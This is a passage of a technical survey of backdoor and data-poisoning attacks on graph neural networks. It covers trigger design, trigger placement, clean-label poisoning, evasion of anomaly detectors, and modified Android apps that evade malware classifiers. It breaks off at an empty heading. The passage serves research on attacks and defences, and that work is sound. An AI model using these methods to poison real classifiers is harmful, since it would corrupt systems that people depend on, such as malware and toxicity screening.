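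The trigger's exact pattern hardly mattered. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with a new random trigger for every graph, compared with 82% with a fixed one. The model seems to have learned a general property of the triggers, such as their unusual density.

The trigger's placement made a large difference on Twitter. The success rate was 82% with randomly chosen nodes, 68% with the nodes that had the most neighbours and 55% with those that had the fewest. It fell to 28% when the attacker chose nodes that already had many edges among them, probably because a dense trigger changes little there. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, the choice of nodes changed the success rate by at most five percentage points.

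The pooling method mattered less. On Twitter, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against GIN, 81% against SAGPool and 84% against HGP-SL, another hierarchical design. The triggers were large, well above the sizes covered by the certified defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, so these results do not show what happens when the trigger is a tiny share of the graph.

### GTA: a different trigger for each graph

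GTA, the attack by Xi and colleagues, uses much smaller triggers and fits each one to its graph. It first finds the part of the graph that has as many nodes as the trigger and needs the fewest edge additions or deletions to match it. Replacing that part with the trigger keeps the number of nodes the same and changes the structure as little as possible.

GTA then builds the trigger from the part it will replace. An attention network represents each node $i$ in that part by a vector $z_i$, which reflects the node's features and its surroundings. Two trigger nodes $i$ and $j$ receive an edge if

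$$\frac{(W_cz_i)\cdot(W_cz_j)}{\lVert W_cz_i\rVert\,\lVert W_cz_j\rVert}\ge\frac12$$

and the features of trigger node $i$ are

$$\tilde x_i=\sigma(W_fz_i+b_f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ are parameters that the attacker trains. The trigger depends on which part of the graph it replaces, and the best part to replace depends on the trigger, so GTA starts with a random part and then updates the trigger and the part it replaces in turn.

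The attacker also has to optimise the trigger and the network together. Xi and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

$$g_t^*=\arg\min_{g_t}\ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),g_t\big),\qquad \theta^*(g_t)=\arg\min_\theta\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,g_t)$$

The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the average distance between the vectors of graphs with triggers and the vectors of graphs in the target class. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is the average distance between the two networks' vectors for clean graphs. An exact solution would require retraining the network $\theta$ for every candidate trigger $g_t$, so GTA instead alternates between small updates to the network and small updates to the trigger generator. When it updates the generator, it estimates how the network will change in its next update.

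As printed, the formula for $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ compares only clean graphs, so the original network already minimises it and the trigger alone would have to produce the attack's effect. In their presentation slides, Xi and colleagues describe training the network on a poisoned set that includes graphs with triggers. This would let the weights amplify the trigger's effect, and it fits the paper's account of an attacker who alters the network's parameters.

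The table shows graph classification results with three-node triggers and access to 1% of the data. The universal trigger is a simpler version of the attack that optimises one trigger for all graphs.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Trigger share | Universal trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 8 | 37% | 87.2% | 100% |
| AIDS | 16 | 19% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Toxicant | 19 | 16% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
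| WinMal | 606 | 0.5% | 94.4% | 100% |

WinMal's call graphs of Windows programs are more than 30 times the size of the molecular graphs, yet GTA succeeded every time and even the universal trigger rarely failed. GTA had a lower success rate under some other conditions. On AIDS, it succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had 5% of the data from the victim's task, but 91.4% of the time with less data. On Toxicant, its success rate was 90.1% when the victim used a random forest as the final classifier.

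Xi and colleagues also attacked Android apps, whose call graphs average 5,737 nodes. Three trigger nodes would be about 0.05% of such a graph. GTA succeeded 97.2% of the time when it could change only connections and 100% when it could also change features. When Xi and colleagues allowed only changes that wouldn't break the app, such as adding function calls that do nothing, the rates were still 94.3% and 96.2%. The dataset has only 211 apps, so a single app can change these rates by a percentage point or more.

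The results for large programs are strong evidence that a small trigger share does not prevent steering, but they do not show exactly how the attack overcomes the dilution. The weights may amplify the trigger, or the readout may not dilute it much. GTA can also change every feature of its trigger nodes, so a large difference $\mu_t-\mu$ could make up for a small share. A large difference could also make the graph easier to detect, and Wang and colleagues' detector did find GTA's triggers easily.

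Deeper networks were slightly more vulnerable. On AIDS, the attack's success rate rose from 95.4% with one layer to 98.0% with two and 99.1% with three. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater complexity, but each extra layer also carries the trigger's influence one edge further.

### Why GTA did worse on nodes

GTA's success rates for node classification were 89.7% on Bitcoin and 69.1% on Facebook, a network of 12,539 pages. These are lower than its rates for whole graphs, although dilution would suggest they should be higher. However, the comparison puts the node-level attack at a disadvantage.

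The attacker had to change one label in the graph task, whereas in the node task the attacker replaced a small part of the network with a trigger, and Xi and colleagues measured success over every unlabelled node within $K$ hops. A Facebook page has about 17 neighbours on average, so a six-node trigger could have around 100 immediate neighbours and many more nodes two edges away. To reach 100% success, the attack had to change the label of every counted node, including those that received only a weak signal.

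This also explains why the success rate first rose and then fell slightly as Xi and colleagues enlarged the node-level trigger from three nodes to 15. A larger trigger is stronger, but more nodes are within its range, and each of them counts towards the success rate. In graph classification, larger triggers consistently did better.

The node-level attacker could also change only 10% of the features of each trigger node, compared with 100% in the graph task. Raising this limit from 1% to 50% increased the success rate on Bitcoin by 15 percentage points. Facebook's features can take only two values, which restricts the attacker further. But the node-level attacker used a trigger with six nodes instead of three and knew the victim's classifier.

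Node-level attacks also succeed almost every time when researchers measure success only on the node that carries the trigger. UGBA, for example, reached a 96.6% success rate on OGB-arxiv by poisoning the training data. GTA's results therefore do not show that whole graphs are easier to manipulate than nodes.

They also come from an attacker who supplies the model and can search directly for weights that respond to three nodes among 606, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

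### Placing trigger nodes far apart

An attacker can also strengthen a small trigger by choosing where to place it. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed the trigger nodes as far apart as possible. Their attacker poisons training graphs without changing the labels. The victim's networks have three layers and a mean readout, so any gain must remain after averaging over the whole graph.

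The method starts from a random node with few neighbours, which is likely to lie near the edge of the graph. It then repeatedly adds the node that is furthest from the nearest node already in the selected set $S$:

$$v_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{v\notin S}\ \min_{u\in S}d(v,u)$$

Here $d(v,u)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between $v$ and $u$. In a chain of nine nodes, a search that starts at node 1 chooses node 9 next, then node 5. The attacker then connects the selected nodes in the pattern of a random subgraph, which creates shortcuts between distant parts of the graph.

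Trigger nodes influence more of the graph when they are far apart, because their neighbourhoods overlap less. In a ring of 40 nodes, five adjacent trigger nodes influence 11 nodes after three layers, counting themselves, while five evenly spaced ones influence 35. The paper also argues that spreading them out disrupts the natural structures that the model would otherwise use to predict the label. This disruption may matter as much as the wider reach, since spreading a signal does not by itself increase the mean.

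*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* reports tests on three chemical datasets and one protein dataset, with five-node triggers in 10% of the training graphs. Compared with random choices, the full method raised the attack success rate by 20 to 38 percentage points against a GCN and by 12 to 28 points against GIN. These gains reflect both where the trigger was placed and which graphs were poisoned. In separate tests of each component on NCI1, one of the chemical datasets, placement contributed more.

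The method also helped when the attacker could change labels. On NCI1, the success rate rose from 66.3% to 86.7% against a GCN and from 71.5% to 91.2% against GIN. These gains again came from a better choice of graphs as well as better placement. The benefit of placement was slightly smaller than in the clean-label tests, which fits the disruption explanation, because a mislabeled graph has fewer natural features that support its label.

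A failed experiment in the same study shows that a model can easily learn small structural changes. The researchers flipped some edges in the poisoned graphs before inserting the trigger, hoping to weaken the natural features so that the model would rely more on the trigger. The attack's success rate fell when they left these flips out at test time. When they included them, it recovered and slightly exceeded the rate for the trigger alone. They concluded that the model had learned the flipped edges as part of the trigger.

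### Small triggers and poisoned data

Wang and colleagues tested several earlier attacks under the same conditions, with four-node triggers in 5% of the training graphs. The table gives the success rates against a GCN.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Trigger share | Random subgraph | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 25% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 17 | 24% | 63.6% | 99.4% |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 12% | 26.1% | 95.3% |
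| PROTEINS_full | 39 | 10% | 51.5% | 73.2% |

The random-subgraph attack did worse on the two datasets with larger graphs, as expected from dilution. But ENZYMES has six classes and the other datasets have two, so a mistake on ENZYMES is less likely to produce the target label by chance. A clean GCN is also only 60.8% accurate on FRANKENSTEIN and 75.6% on PROTEINS_full, so ordinary errors may account for some of the attack's successes there.

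GTA's success rate fell clearly only on PROTEINS_full, where it was 81.0% against GIN and 94.0% against SAGPool. SAGPool's attention may have helped the attack by giving more weight to the trigger nodes, but on AIDS GTA's rate was lower against SAGPool (87.0%) than against GIN (93.2%). An optimised trigger can evidently steer a model that the victim trains on poisoned data, even when the trigger makes up only about a tenth of the graph.

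An attacker can often overcome the remaining dilution by using a larger trigger. When Wang and colleagues varied the trigger size in their own attack, larger triggers succeeded more often on every dataset, but they also raised the detection AUC. Dilution may therefore make an attack easier to detect even when it doesn't stop it from working.

Steering by itself seems no harder for small graphs than for single nodes. This is less certain for graphs with hundreds or thousands of nodes. GTA succeeded on such graphs with trigger shares below 1%, but only when the attacker supplied the model. The poisoning experiments used much larger shares, so it is unclear whether ordinary training on poisoned data would amplify such a small trigger enough.

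## Why poisoned graphs look unusual

A trigger strong enough to change a graph's label often makes the graph's connections or features differ from those of normal graphs in the dataset. This difference is called structural deviation. Wang and colleagues attribute it to triggers with rare shapes. Their experiments support that explanation, although the size of the graphs and how the attacker inserts the trigger probably matter too.

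They express the attacker's goal as a limit on a detector's response. Let $f_o$ be a detector trained on clean graphs, and let $m(G;g_t)$ be the graph $G$ after the attacker has inserted the trigger $g_t$. The attacker wants

$$\text{diff}\big(f_o(m(G;g_t)),\ f_o(G)\big)\le\epsilon$$

where diff is the difference between the two anomaly scores and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker will accept. A defender usually has no clean copy of the same graph, and can only compare it with other graphs, as the detection AUC does. If clean molecules score between 1.5 and 3.5, a trigger that raises one molecule's score from 1.8 to 2.3 leaves it well within the normal range.

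### How a detector scores a whole graph

*Towards Self-Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced SIGNET, the detector behind most of the AUC figures in this section. SIGNET trains only on normal graphs and compares each one with its dual hypergraph, in which every edge becomes a node and every node becomes a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of nodes. In a chain of three atoms A–B–C, the bonds AB and BC become nodes, and atom B becomes the hyperedge that joins them.

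Two neural networks then pick out the most informative part of each description. If these parts are $G^{(s)}$ and $G^{*(s)}$, the anomaly score is

$$s(G)=-I\big(G^{(s)};G^{*(s)}\big)$$

Here $I$ is an estimate of their mutual information, which measures how much one part reveals about the other. Training increases this estimate for normal graphs. In molecules, for example, the detector can learn which bond arrangements usually accompany which atoms. An unfamiliar combination tends to lower the estimate and therefore raise the score.

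Many other methods create the second description by randomly altering the graph. Liu and colleagues avoided this because random changes can make a normal graph resemble an anomaly, and training on such pairs would make the detector less sensitive. SIGNET also returns the part of the graph that led to its score, which could help a defender locate a trigger.

Wang and colleagues chose SIGNET because it had performed best in a recent benchmark study. They also tested their own attack with two other detectors, OCGIN and GLocalKD. OCGIN learns to represent normal graphs as points near a common centre and scores a new graph by its distance from that centre. GLocalKD trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and scores a graph by the error in the reproduction, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar graphs.

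Assuming that the detector can be trained on clean graphs favours the defender, because someone who suspects that their training set contains poisoned graphs would first need a source of graphs they can trust.

### Rare patterns are good triggers and bad disguises

A motif is a small subgraph that occurs in a type of network significantly more often than it would by chance. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) considers all eight connected patterns of three or four nodes, from a chain of three nodes to a group of four in which every pair is connected. Some of these patterns are rare or absent in a particular dataset, so "rare motif" here means an uncommon pattern.

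The advantage of a rare pattern is easy to calculate. Suppose that 5% of the training graphs are poisoned, and that all of these have the trigger and the target label. The same pattern occurs naturally in a share $q$ of the clean graphs, and half of those graphs belong to the target class. Among all training graphs with the pattern, the share with the target label is

$$P(y_t\mid g_t)=\frac{0.05+0.95\,q/2}{0.05+0.95\,q}$$

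If the pattern occurs in 1% of clean graphs, 92% of the training graphs that contain it have the target label, so the model can treat it as strong evidence for that label. If it occurs in 90% of clean graphs, the share falls to 53%, and the pattern is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues call this reliance on rare patterns shortcut learning.

Rarity also makes the trigger easy to detect. Consider a detector that flags every graph containing the pattern. All poisoned graphs receive the high score, as does a share $q$ of the clean ones. If ties count as half, then

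$$\text{AUC}=(1-q)+\frac q2=1-\frac q2$$

The AUC is 99.5% for the rare pattern and 55% for the common one. A real defender doesn't know which pattern to look for, but a detector trained on clean graphs can still give a high score to a pattern that rarely appears in them.

Zheng and colleagues chose their triggers by counting motifs in the target class and in the other classes. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the method, the attacker prefers motifs that are absent from the dataset, occur mainly in the target class, or have many internal connections. To place the trigger, the attacker ranks nodes by their structural position and by how much removing them changes a surrogate model's output. Zheng and colleagues defined stealth as preserving accuracy on clean graphs, so they had no reason to avoid unusual patterns.

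Wang and colleagues compared this attack with a version that uses a common motif. On the AIDS molecules, the two triggers were the dataset's rarest and most common motifs. The table gives their results with a GCN.

| Dataset | Rare motif: ASR | Rare motif: AUC | Common motif: ASR | Common motif: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92.7% | 99.7% | 56.1% | 89.4% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 80.6% | 89.6% | 59.2% | 69.2% |
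| PROTEINS_full | 70.9% | 79.2% | 48.6% | 64.7% |
| ENZYMES | 21.7% | 71.4% | 15.2% | 66.2% |

The common motif had a lower success rate and a lower AUC on every dataset. The same was true with GIN and SAGPool, so the trade-off appeared in all twelve comparisons. It was sometimes a poor one for the attacker. With SAGPool on PROTEINS_full, switching to the common motif lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points but the AUC by only one point.

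Using a rare motif did not guarantee a successful attack either. On ENZYMES, the rare motif produced the target label only slightly more often than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among the six classes, yet the poisoned graphs were still fairly easy to detect.

On AIDS, SIGNET still had an AUC of 89.4% when the attacker used the most common motif, so it must have detected more than the presence of a rare pattern. To insert even a common motif, the attacker has to change the connections among existing atoms, which could make it look out of place by breaking a ring or giving an atom an unusual number of bonds.

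### What summary statistics miss

Xi and colleagues based their claim that GTA is evasive partly on three graph statistics. Average degree, the average number of neighbours per node, changed by less than 0.016 for GTA and two simpler versions of it, and by 0.0076 for GTA on the AIDS dataset. On the same dataset, average eccentricity, the average distance from each node to the node furthest from it, changed by 1.7%. Algebraic connectivity, which measures how hard it is to split the graph into separate parts, changed by 3.3%.

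These small numbers are less reassuring than they look. The average degree of a graph with $|E|$ edges and $N$ nodes is

$$\bar d=\frac{2|E|}{N}$$

so it depends only on how many edges and nodes there are. An AIDS molecule has about 16 atoms, and one extra bond raises its average degree by about 0.13. GTA's change of 0.0076 therefore corresponds to a net change of about 0.06 bonds per molecule. But an attacker who removes one bond and adds another somewhere else has a net change of zero, even if the resulting molecule is very strange.

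Average degree is an even weaker test on large graphs. In WinMal, whose call graphs average 606 nodes, GTA changed the average degree by only 0.00002. One extra edge in such a graph would change it by about 0.003, so almost any three-node trigger would pass the test.

None of the three statistics covers node features, and GTA could change all the features of its trigger nodes. Its generator can also produce fractional values. If a dataset records an atom's type as a single 1 among zeros, a node with 0.4 in one position and 0.7 in another corresponds to no atom, but these values don't affect the graph's average degree.

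These blind spots help explain why SIGNET still reached an AUC of 99.3% against GTA on AIDS. Besides the differences in set-up described earlier, Wang and colleagues used triggers of four nodes instead of three. The larger triggers may account for some of the AUC, but GTA does nothing to make its features resemble normal ones at either size.

GTA was much better at evading Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a trained model for a backdoor, which Xi and colleagues adapted for graphs. For each class, the defence looks for the smallest change that would make the model assign all other graphs to that class. An unusually small change suggests that the class is the target of a backdoor. In models attacked with one trigger for all graphs, the sizes of these changes differed clearly between the two classes. With GTA, they resembled those in a clean model. Fitting the trigger to each graph seems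 to hide the backdoor from this kind of search, but it does not make the individual graphs look normal.

### Trigger share and graph size

Wang and colleagues' four-node triggers made up 10% to 25% of an average graph. The table lists these shares alongside GTA's detection AUC for each type of classifier.

| Dataset | Trigger share | GCN | GIN | SAGPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 25% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
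| FRANKENSTEIN | 24% | 100% | 91.1% | 80.5% |
| ENZYMES | 12% | 71.2% | 76.4% | 70.4% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 78.6% |

With a GCN, GTA was far easier to detect on the two datasets with small graphs. A simple model shows why size could have this effect. Suppose that a detector examines only the mean of one feature, which varies independently and normally between nodes with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $M$ trigger nodes each exceed the normal value by $\delta$, then

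$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{M\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2N}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For four trigger nodes that each deviate by three standard deviations, the AUC is 98% in a graph of 16 nodes, 91% in one of 39 and 64% in one of 600. Larger graphs also have more places where a given four-node pattern can arise naturally, which makes the pattern less suspicious. But a pattern that never occurs in clean graphs could still give away a graph of any size.

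The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. If trigger share had no effect, the two datasets with the largest shares would still have the two highest AUCs by chance one time in six. Both of those datasets contain small molecules, while ENZYMES and PROTEINS_full describe proteins, so the type of data could explain the gap. Size does not explain the results within each pair, since PROTEINS_full has a lower trigger share than ENZYMES but a higher AUC. With SAGPool, the AUCs for FRANKENSTEIN and PROTEINS_full are also nearly the same.

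Features may partly explain the differences between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that even small changes to features in the FRANKENSTEIN dataset could produce high anomaly scores. The measurements also vary for unexplained reasons. The random-subgraph attack does not adapt its trigger to the classifier, yet its AUC on FRANKENSTEIN was 80.4% with GCN, 85.7% with GIN and 64.9% with SAGPool. Differences of 10 or 20 points between datasets may therefore mean little.

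The rise in AUC with larger triggers also fits the size explanation, but adding trigger nodes increases the total change as well as the share of the graph that changes. A better test would keep the trigger at four nodes and compare small and large graphs of the same kind. It would also need graphs with hundreds of nodes, since the benchmark graphs are too small on average to show what happens when a trigger makes up 1% of a graph.

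### Adding nodes instead of replacing them

GTA and the random-subgraph attack overwrite part of the original graph. *BadImplant* describes an attack that keeps all the original nodes and edges and adds the trigger as new nodes, which by default connect to the graph through a single edge.

The paper compares the two approaches when the attacker plants three triggers at once, each with its own target label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted into graphs, replacement had success rates of 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1%, and accuracy on clean graphs fell from 90.6% to 18.1%. Adding nodes had success rates of at least 99.8% for all three triggers, and clean accuracy was 90.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs converted in the same way, both approaches succeeded at least 99% of the time.

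*BadImplant* attributes the failures to interference between the triggers and to damage to the original structure. These causes may not fully explain the collapse on MNIST, where most of the training graphs were still clean. Earlier single-trigger replacement attacks preserved clean accuracy much better, so the result may depend on the details of this experiment.

The comparison shows that adding nodes can be more effective, but it does not measure detection AUC, so the graphs could still look unusual. On ENZYMES, the trigger has about seven nodes, with roughly 17 of the 21 possible connections between them. That is about 80%, compared with about 12% for graphs in the dataset as a whole. An added trigger is therefore a dense cluster with random features, attached by one edge. *BadImplant* suggests that placing the trigger at random makes it harder to detect, but it tests only two defences,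 and both try to neutralise a backdoor. One adds noise to the inputs, and the other prunes and retrains the model.

The experiments do add to the evidence that small triggers can change a model's predictions through poisoned data alone. On CIFAR-10, where graphs average 118 nodes, triggers of about two nodes succeeded at least 99% of the time. The attack was not stealthy in other respects, because it used false labels and its three triggers together poisoned the equivalent of about 13.5% of the training graphs.

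### Triggers without an inserted subgraph

Attackers can also avoid subgraph triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, argue that such triggers often introduce detectable anomalies. They propose three alternatives: changing edges based on how similar the connected nodes are, removing edges based on how many neighbours the nodes have, and masking features that strongly affect the model's output.

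An attacker can also choose which graphs to poison by tracking forgetting events, in which a model misclassifies a training example it had earlier classified correctly. Poisoning only the most useful examples lets the attacker reach a given success rate with fewer poisoned graphs.

Small edits can work as triggers. In the clean-label experiment described earlier, a model learned flipped edges as part of the trigger, which the researchers had not intended. Removing edges also cannot create a dense cluster like the one *BadImplant* adds. But even a small edit can be conspicuous. Removing one bond can split a molecule in two, and the results on FRANKENSTEIN suggest that small feature changes can be easy to detect.

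### Molecules that can exist and programs that still run

Some poisoned molecular graphs are chemically impossible as well as unusual. In most compounds, a neutral carbon atom forms four bonds and a neutral oxygen atom forms two. If an attacker connects four atoms so that each is bonded to the other three, a carbon atom has one bond left for the rest of the molecule, but an oxygen atom already has too many. A defender can find such errors with a simple chemical check, without a trained anomaly detector. However, a graph that passes the check may still not correspond to a real compound, and Xi and colleagues note that this is fundamentally difficult to verify.

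A malicious program has to keep working after the attacker has changed its call graph. Xi and colleagues tested GTA under this constraint by converting Android apps into call graphs, inserting triggers and converting the graphs back into apps. They kept all the original calls. New calls could start only from methods the attacker controlled, and could lead only to other external methods or to internal methods that read data without changing it. When the attack also changed features, it could alter only 15 of each method's 40 features, and only by increasing how often certain instructions appeared.

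They installed the modified apps on an Android device, tested their functions and checked the system logs for crashes and errors. They also converted the apps back into call graphs to confirm that the added calls were still there. The apps passed all these checks. The restrictions lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points and clean accuracy by about one additional percentage point.

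A working app can still have an unusual call graph. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that a defender might decompile the app, find the calls that do nothing and remove them. In their experiment, GTA satisfied a strict validity requirement, but they did not test it against a detector such as SIGNET.

These requirements help a defender more in some applications than in others. In a social network, almost any pattern of friendships is possible, and the attacker is limited mainly by how many accounts they control. Graphs made from fingerprints are harder to manipulate because an attacker would have to alter the print itself to produce the desired graph. Similarly, if each node represents a patch of an image, a cluster of extra nodes attached by one edge may not correspond to any image, so an attacker who can submit only images might be unable to use it.

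## What false labels reveal, and what keeping true labels costs

A false label can expose a poisoned graph even when its structure looks normal. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between a graph's content and its label "semantic deviation". Suppose an attacker inserts the trigger into a molecule whose structure marks it as inactive, then relabels the molecule as active. A chemist could recognise the label as wrong without knowing about the trigger. Clean-label poisoning avoids this mismatch because it keeps the true labels, but it also makes the model less likely to learn the trigger.

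Semantic deviation can also occur alone, as in attacks that change only the training labels. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) describes one such attack on nodes, which uses features that nodes already have as its trigger and reached a success rate of 99%.

### How visible a false label is

A defender needs a way to judge which label a graph should have. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, suggest using GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the parts of a graph most responsible for a prediction. The defender would collect these parts for each class and flag any graph that lacks the ones typical of its labelled class. Xu and Picek left testing this kind of filter to future work.

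A simpler check is to train a classifier on trusted graphs and flag every label it disagrees with. How well this works depends on how clearly the content determines the label. Wang and colleagues' clean GCN was 98.6% accurate on AIDS and 60.8% accurate on FRANKENSTEIN. If 5% of the training graphs have false labels, and the classifier makes errors at the same rate on every kind of graph, the check would give roughly these results:

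| Dataset | False labels flagged | True labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 49 of 50 | 13 of 950 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 66 of 108 | 807 of 2,060 |

On AIDS, the defender could inspect 62 graphs and find nearly all the poisoned ones. On FRANKENSTEIN, the defender could not tell the false labels from the classifier's own mistakes. Semantic deviation is therefore a serious risk for the attacker only when the task is fairly easy.

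### Why true labels weaken the backdoor

Consider a model with two possible labels. Let $c$ be the evidence for the target label in a graph's own content, and let $w$ be the weight the model gives to the trigger. The model assigns the target label to a graph with the trigger with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+w)}}$$

Standard training on a poisoned graph with the target label increases $w$ in proportion to $1-p$, the part of the label that the model does not yet predict.

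In dirty-label poisoning, the graph's content is evidence for a class other than its label. If $c=-3$ and the model has not yet learned the trigger, $p$ is about 0.05 and the push on $w$ is 0.95. Only the trigger distinguishes this graph from correctly labelled ones, so the model has to rely on it. In clean-label poisoning, the content already supports the label. If $c=3$, $p$ is about 0.95 and the push is only 0.05, about 20 times weaker.

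The attacker still needs a strong trigger at test time, when the input belongs to another class. To change the predicted label of a graph with $c=-3$, $w$ has to exceed 3. A model trained on true labels can fit all its poisoned examples well without giving the trigger that much weight.

*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* describes a clean-label attack as a competition between the trigger and the graph's normal features. In its experiments on NCI1, enlarging a random trigger from 10% to 50% of the average graph size made the attack succeed more often, but the largest triggers visibly disrupted the graphs.

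### The AIDS molecules with true and false labels

Wang and colleagues ran five earlier attacks on the AIDS dataset with both false and true labels. One of them, LIA, inserts a fixed pattern at the nodes that matter least to the model's predictions.

| Attack | ASR, false labels | ASR, true labels | AUC, false labels | AUC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 85.4% | 37.1% | 98.1% | 61.0% |
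| LIA | 85.5% | 57.6% | 97.2% | 59.4% |
| GTA | 93.2% | 91.9% | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Rare motif | 92.7% | 84.4% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Common motif | 56.1% | 1.8% | 89.4% | 71.9% |

Keeping true labels does not hide a conspicuous trigger. GTA and the rare motif remained almost perfectly detectable, and GTA's success rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points. Its optimised trigger seems so easy to learn that the model picks it up even when the content already explains the label. By contrast, the common motif's success rate was 1.8%, close to the clean model's error rate of 1.4%, so the model may have learned no backdoor.

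The detection score that Wang and colleagues define depends only on the graph, so changing a graph's label cannot change its score. False labels therefore cannot explain the large drop for the random subgraph, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they make poisoned graphs more anomalous. Another possible cause is that clean-label poisoning puts the trigger into graphs of the target class instead of other classes, and the same trigger may stand out less in target-class graphs. A defender could make the score depend on labels by training a separate detector for each class, but Wang and colleagues describe only a detector trained on clean graphs.

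The lower AUC may also help the attacker during training only. At test time, the attacker inserts the trigger into graphs from other classes, regardless of how the training data was labeled. If the trigger stands out more in those graphs, a detector that screens new inputs could still find them.

Clean-label poisoning also uses up the target class quickly. AIDS has 400 target-class graphs, about 200 of them in the training half. Poisoning 5% of all 1,000 training graphs means altering 50 of those 200. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clean-label attacks may be weaker when the target class is small.

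### A dispute over the first clean-label attack on graphs

Image researchers had found that poisoning only target-class examples, without further changes, was ineffective, but Xu and Picek reported that it worked well on graphs. They inserted the random-subgraph trigger described earlier, with its usual size and density, into target-class graphs. In NCI1, whose compounds average about 30 atoms, the trigger would be six atoms joined by about 12 of the 15 possible bonds, so the molecules would have looked very strange even though their labels were true.

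With a poisoning rate of 10%, success rates ranged from 84.9% to 98.5%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Xu and Picek suggest that a graph neural network learns several structures that each indicate a class and adds the trigger to them, which would explain why it learns a pattern it does not need. However, they do not report how often a clean model gives the target label to the same rewired graphs, so part of the success may come from damage to the molecules.

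Meguro, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks*, argue that these rates are too high for a different reason. Xu and Picek chose target-class graphs at random, including some that a model would mistake for another class. Such a graph has a true label, but its content suggests another class, so $c$ is negative and the trigger best explains the label. In effect, the model learns from the graph as if its label were false. Meguro and colleagues therefore let the attacker poison only graphs that the attacker's own model classifies correctly.

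They reran Xu and Picek's attack under this rule and compared it with their own. The figures below are for an attacker who does not know the victim's model.

| Dataset and network | Xu and Picek, original | Xu and Picek, rerun | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1, GCN | 98.5% | 33.5% | 68.6% |
| NCI1, GIN | 97.6% | 37.5% | 73.4% |
| MUTAG, GCN | 87.8% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| MUTAG, GIN | 84.9% | 21.1% | 73.2% |

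The new rule could account for much of the drop. Meguro and colleagues' clean GCN was only 65.4% accurate on NCI1, so random selection could include many graphs that the model misclassifies. But they also counted a success only if a clean model had classified the original graph correctly, which removes accidental successes. The training also differed, because Xu and Picek planted the backdoor in a model already trained on clean data. Without a test that changes only the selection rule, it is unclear how much Xu and Picek overestimated their attack.

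The rule is useful for studying whether a trigger can compete with content that supports the label. A real attacker has no reason to follow it, because the misclassified graphs still have true labels and would pass an expert's audit. An audit that uses a classifier could flag them, though, because its predictions would disagree with their labels.

### Changing the graphs or choosing better ones

Meguro and colleagues' own attack has no fixed trigger pattern. It pairs each target-class graph with a graph from the other class and changes edges to bring their vectors closer together. Let $\ell$ be one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have an edge and 0 if they don't. Each possible change receives the score

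$$s_{ij}=(2A_{ij}-1)\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

An existing edge with a gradient of 0.3 has a score of 0.3, because removing it should reduce $\ell$. A missing edge with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of 0.5, so the attacker would add it first.

The attacker first moves the graphs from the other class towards their target-class partners, producing the inputs that the victim's model should later misclassify. The attacker then moves the target-class graphs towards these inputs and adds the altered target-class graphs to the training set with their true labels. Training on them extends the region that the model assigns to the target class.

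The success rates probably overstate how well this attack works. The attacker selects the graphs from other classes that the attacker's model classifies with the least confidence, and the published formula measures success on those graphs. An arbitrary graph might be harder to misclassify.

A defence that looks for unusually influential edges had detection rates below 20% against the attack in most cases. But it flagged a graph only if the graph's score exceeded every clean test graph's score. With such a strict threshold, a low detection rate is weak evidence that the attacked graphs look normal.

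*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* chooses which training graphs to poison in almost the opposite way. Meguro and colleagues poison the target-class graphs that their model classifies most confidently, whereas this study picks graphs that are hard to classify. One version trains a GCN on clean data and picks the graphs with the lowest predicted probability for their true class. The other picks graphs that the model repeatedly goes from classifying correctly to misclassifying during training.

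Hard graphs help because, by the formula above, they give a larger initial push. A graph with $c=0.2$ gives an initial push of 0.45, more than nine times the push from a graph with $c=3$. Choosing hard graphs accounts for part of the higher success rates reported earlier for placing trigger nodes far apart. Wang and colleagues also choose hard graphs in their own attack.

Choosing hard graphs helps partly through the effect that Meguro and colleagues wanted to exclude. The hardest graphs are those the model misclassifies, so they resemble mislabelled examples. Choosing them restores some of the influence that false labels have on training, but also some of the semantic deviation that a classifier could detect.

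### Clean-label attacks on nodes

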